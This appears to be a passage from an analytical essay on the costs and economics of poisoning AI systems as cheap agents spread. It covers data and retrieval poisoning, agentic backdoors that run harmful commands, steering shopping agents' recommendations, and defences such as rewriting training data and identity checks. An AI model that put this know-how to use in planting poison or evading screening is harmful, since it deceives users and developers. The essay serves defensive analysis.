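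The researchers tested both ideas. For the first, they used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Searching the whole collection with conventional software cost $1.50 and found about 300 passwords, though nearly a third of the results were false alarms. A language model found twice as many, with fewer than 5 per cent false alarms, but cost $60 to $100. The extra passwords would justify the expense only if each was worth more than 40 cents. Finding private facts about individual employees took a stronger model, which would have cost several thousand dollars to run on the whole collection.

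For the second idea, the team had a model examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model flagged problems in 54 of them. The team confirmed 19, three of them serious. The search cost $270, or $90 per serious problem.

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues considered several of these attacks too expensive to use widely. If costs fell 13-fold a year, they would fall 47-fold in 18 months, and the search of the browser extensions would now cost less than $6. If "several thousand dollars" means $3,000, studying one employee's email cost $20 then and would cost about 43 cents now. Reading the employee's roughly 3,300 emails at ten seconds each would take a person nine hours. These are extrapolations, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with current models.

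AI agents could make it profitable to poison many AI systems that now have too few users to interest an attacker. Suppose it takes $1,000 of skilled labour to work out how a small shop's recommender learns, and a successful attack would earn $300, so nobody would bother. If an agent can do the same work for $20, the shop becomes a worthwhile target, and so do thousands like it. An attacker could also corrupt the memories of individual users' assistants, which has so far made sense only for valuable victims.

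Some attacks would still lose money. In Florêncio and Herley's example, an attacker had to find out the names of a million people's dogs to earn $1. At 43 cents a person, that would cost $430,000.

Unreliable agents are less of a problem for attackers than for employers. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. But as Carlini and colleagues point out, if a tenth of an attacker's attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. Fake accounts are a partial exception, because a mistake on one account can help the developer find others that the same person controls.

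### What a steered recommendation earns when agents buy

Assistants such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can buy things and carry out other tasks for their users. This could raise an attacker's income by much more than cheap text lowers the costs. The monthly income from a poisoned recommendation is roughly

income = requests × change in recommendations × share that end in a purchase × profit per sale

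Suppose people ask a chatbot for running shoes 100,000 times a month, and poisoning makes it recommend the seller's brand in an extra 2 per cent of its answers. If 5 per cent of those 2,000 recommendations lead to a purchase, the seller gets 100 extra sales and earns $3,500 at $35 each, close to the $4,000 in the original example. If an agent places the order itself and completes the purchase 60 per cent of the time, the seller gets 1,200 extra sales and earns $42,000. These figures are invented, but the purchase rate probably does rise a great deal when people stop checking each recommendation.

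The larger income makes some unprofitable attacks profitable. With the seller's other figures unchanged, the seller would lose about $6,700 by planting the 263,000 comments if people made the purchases, but would gain about $109,000 if agents did. Having agents prepare and place all the comments for free would save the seller only about $16,000. Japanese phone numbers and random sampling of votes were together enough to stop the seller in the earlier comparison, but no longer would be.

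Several things could limit the attacker's income. A shopping agent can look up current prices and reviews before it buys, and these may matter more than a slight preference in its weights. Users can ask to approve each order or return shoes they don't like. The agent's operator has a record of every purchase, so it can notice a sudden rise in one brand's sales more easily than a chatbot company can find out what people bought after reading an answer. If the operator has to pay for bad purchases, it has more reason to check for such changes.

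Agents also make retrieval a more valuable target for attackers. *FORGE* (2026) examines research agents, which search for documents over many steps and write a long report. What an agent reads early affects what it searches for next, so one planted document can lead it to others and influence the whole report.

A chatbot with an intruder's backdoor can only give a harmful answer, which someone then has to believe or act on. The agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* runs the harmful command itself. The intruder doesn't need to persuade anyone, so a larger share of successful attacks leads to income.

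### Cheaper screening and testing

Developers use far more AI in defence than any one attacker uses in an attack, so they save more money when its price falls. The shoe seller needs 8,000 questions to detect a small change. At 500 tokens for each question and answer, these take about 4 million tokens, which cost $10 at $2.50 per million. The developer's 8 million questions about 1,000 kinds of product cost $10,000 for each version of the model. If the price falls 13-fold, the seller saves about $9 and the developer saves about $9,200 per version. A developer who releases a version every five hours would spend about $1.3 million a year instead of $17.5 million.

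Reading a training set also gets cheaper. If prices fall 13-fold a year for two years, the cost of having a language model read 15 trillion tokens would drop from $1.9 million to about $11,000, less than the small classifier costs to run now. The slower rate of 4.7-fold a year may be more realistic, because the abilities of the cheapest models are no longer new, but it would still cut the cost to about $85,000.

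The biggest saving could come from using AI to check false alarms. Having people check the 15 million honest documents flagged in the earlier example would have cost $5 million, but Gemini 4 Neon could read them all for about $22,500. The developer could then put the honest documents back into the training set instead of discarding them.

This works only if the second model can tell which documents are poisoned. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4 recognised only 5 to 8 per cent of the agent-written poison. If the first filter flagged 248 of 250 poisoned documents and the second model recognised the same share as GPT-4, the second check would put roughly 230 of them back into the training set. Discarding everything the filter flags would be safer.

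Agents can also help trace an attack, for example by comparing when accounts registered and which pages they posted on. Searching the training data for a suspicious phrase may not be enough. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites follow-up work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who found that a backdoor's trigger doesn't have to appear in the training text.

Lower prices for running AI models don't make it much cheaper to repair a poisoned one. A developer who has to retrain the model from scratch still needs the same number of chip-hours.

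### Rewriting the training data

Defenders can have a model rewrite the training data, with little need to detect poison. In the experiment on planted web comments, rewriting removed most strings of random characters but left about two thirds of the product opinions intact. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) describes a version for fine-tuning data. For each training example, the software finds similar examples in a collection of harmless ones and shows them to the rewriting model, so that it doesn't have to rely on its own judgement alone about what a safe version might look like.

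The experiments covered four small open models and five kinds of backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples as a guide | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without a guide | 40.2% |
| Filtering suspicious words as the finished model answers | 49.0% |
| Changing the training method to make the model more consistent | 68.6% |

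In a timing test on one model, rewriting training examples with a guide increased the total time for rewriting, training and testing by 38.5 per cent, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Filtering the finished model's answers instead increased the total time more than sevenfold. Each training example is rewritten only once, but a developer would have to pay for filtering as long as people used the model.

Halloran and Bhatt also prove that, under their assumptions, the guide makes a harmless result more likely. The proof doesn't quantify the increase, and the attack still succeeded nearly a third of the time in the experiments. They found that their method also weakened attacks without a trigger by 55 per cent on average, but these attacks too were meant to make models comply with harmful requests.

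A comment that praises one brand of running shoe looks harmless, so the rewriting model may leave it unchanged. The developer could instruct the model to remove all opinions about products, but a chatbot trained on the result would probably give less useful advice about shoes and rely more on the pages it retrieves.

### When honest text also comes from agents

Some defences try to detect machine-written text, and they will work less well as honest people let agents write for them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. That figure is an upper bound, and most of these agents may never publish anything. But many people already use AI to write reviews, answer questions and document software.

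Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens style as evidence. When a developer sees that a document looks AI-written, the odds that someone planted it change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of planted text that is AI-written) ÷ (share of honest text that is AI-written)

| AI-written share of planted text | AI-written share of honest text | How much AI style raises the odds | Honest text lost by removing all AI-written text |
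|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19 times | 5% |
| 95% | 50% | 1.9 times | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | Not at all | 95% |

The table assumes that the developer can recognise AI-written text perfectly. In practice, recognising it is getting harder. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can barely distinguish the best models' writing from human writing. AI-generated images are also getting harder to recognise. Epoch AI found that American adults correctly identify 54 per cent of images from models released since 2025, compared with about 71 per cent for early Midjourney models.

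Comparing documents also becomes less useful. Thousands of similar reviews used to suggest that one person had written them all. If thousands of real customers ask the same assistant to write up their experience, their reviews will be similar too. A developer who removed them as duplicates would lose honest opinions, while an attacker could tell an agent to vary the style of every planted review.

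A developer that rewrites its training data removes differences in style, so it has to screen for suspicious writing first. It should also record where each document came from, because few clues remain in the rewritten text.

Some poisoned data may come from agents doing legitimate tasks, because developers often record an agent's work and use it to train another model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an attack in which planted text misleads the first agent while it works, and the second model learns the bad behaviour from the record. The record comes from a trusted system doing a genuine task, so checking who supplied it wouldn't reveal the attack.

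Information about a contribution's source is still more useful than its style. A shop can check whether the account behind a review bought the shoes, and a website can check how long an account has existed and whether other users have found its contributions helpful. An agent can imitate an honest customer's writing for a fraction of a cent, but it can't add a past purchase to an account's history.

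### What stays scarce

Phone numbers could even become more expensive as agents get better. If agents can hold conversations for almost nothing, more people may want fake accounts, while the supply of SIM cards stays much the same. Account sellers could then raise their prices and keep part of what attackers save on labour.

Identity checks are less secure if they rely on pictures or voices. Zhang and colleagues cite voice verification error rates of up to 23 per cent against high-quality synthetic speech. AI may also make it much cheaper to produce a convincing fake photograph of a passport. Requiring a payment or purchase is a safer check, since the attacker has to spend money however capable the software is.

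Volunteers can supply real accounts for free. AdNews reported in August 2026 that a Reddit group about poisoning AI had gained 46,000 followers since January. If one in 200 of those followers voted on a chatbot's answers as the group wished, they would cast 230 votes, more than the 200 in the baseline attack. Their accounts would have genuine phone numbers and long histories, so neither identity checks nor account-age requirements would keep them out. A cap on each account's influence would at least force the group to recruit one person for every vote.

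Agents can't shorten a waiting period either. An attacker can use them to run a thousand accounts at once, but if the developer counts votes only from accounts that are at least six months old, the attacker still has to wait six months and keep the accounts from being closed.

Developers also need things that agents can't fully supply. Agents can't provide real cases of poisoning to test a filter on, and they can't replace honest feedback on rare subjects without adding their own biases. Someone also has to decide whether a sudden preference for a running shoe is the result of an attack or a sign that the shoe is good. An agent can gather the evidence cheaply, but it may have learned about the shoe from the same planted pages.
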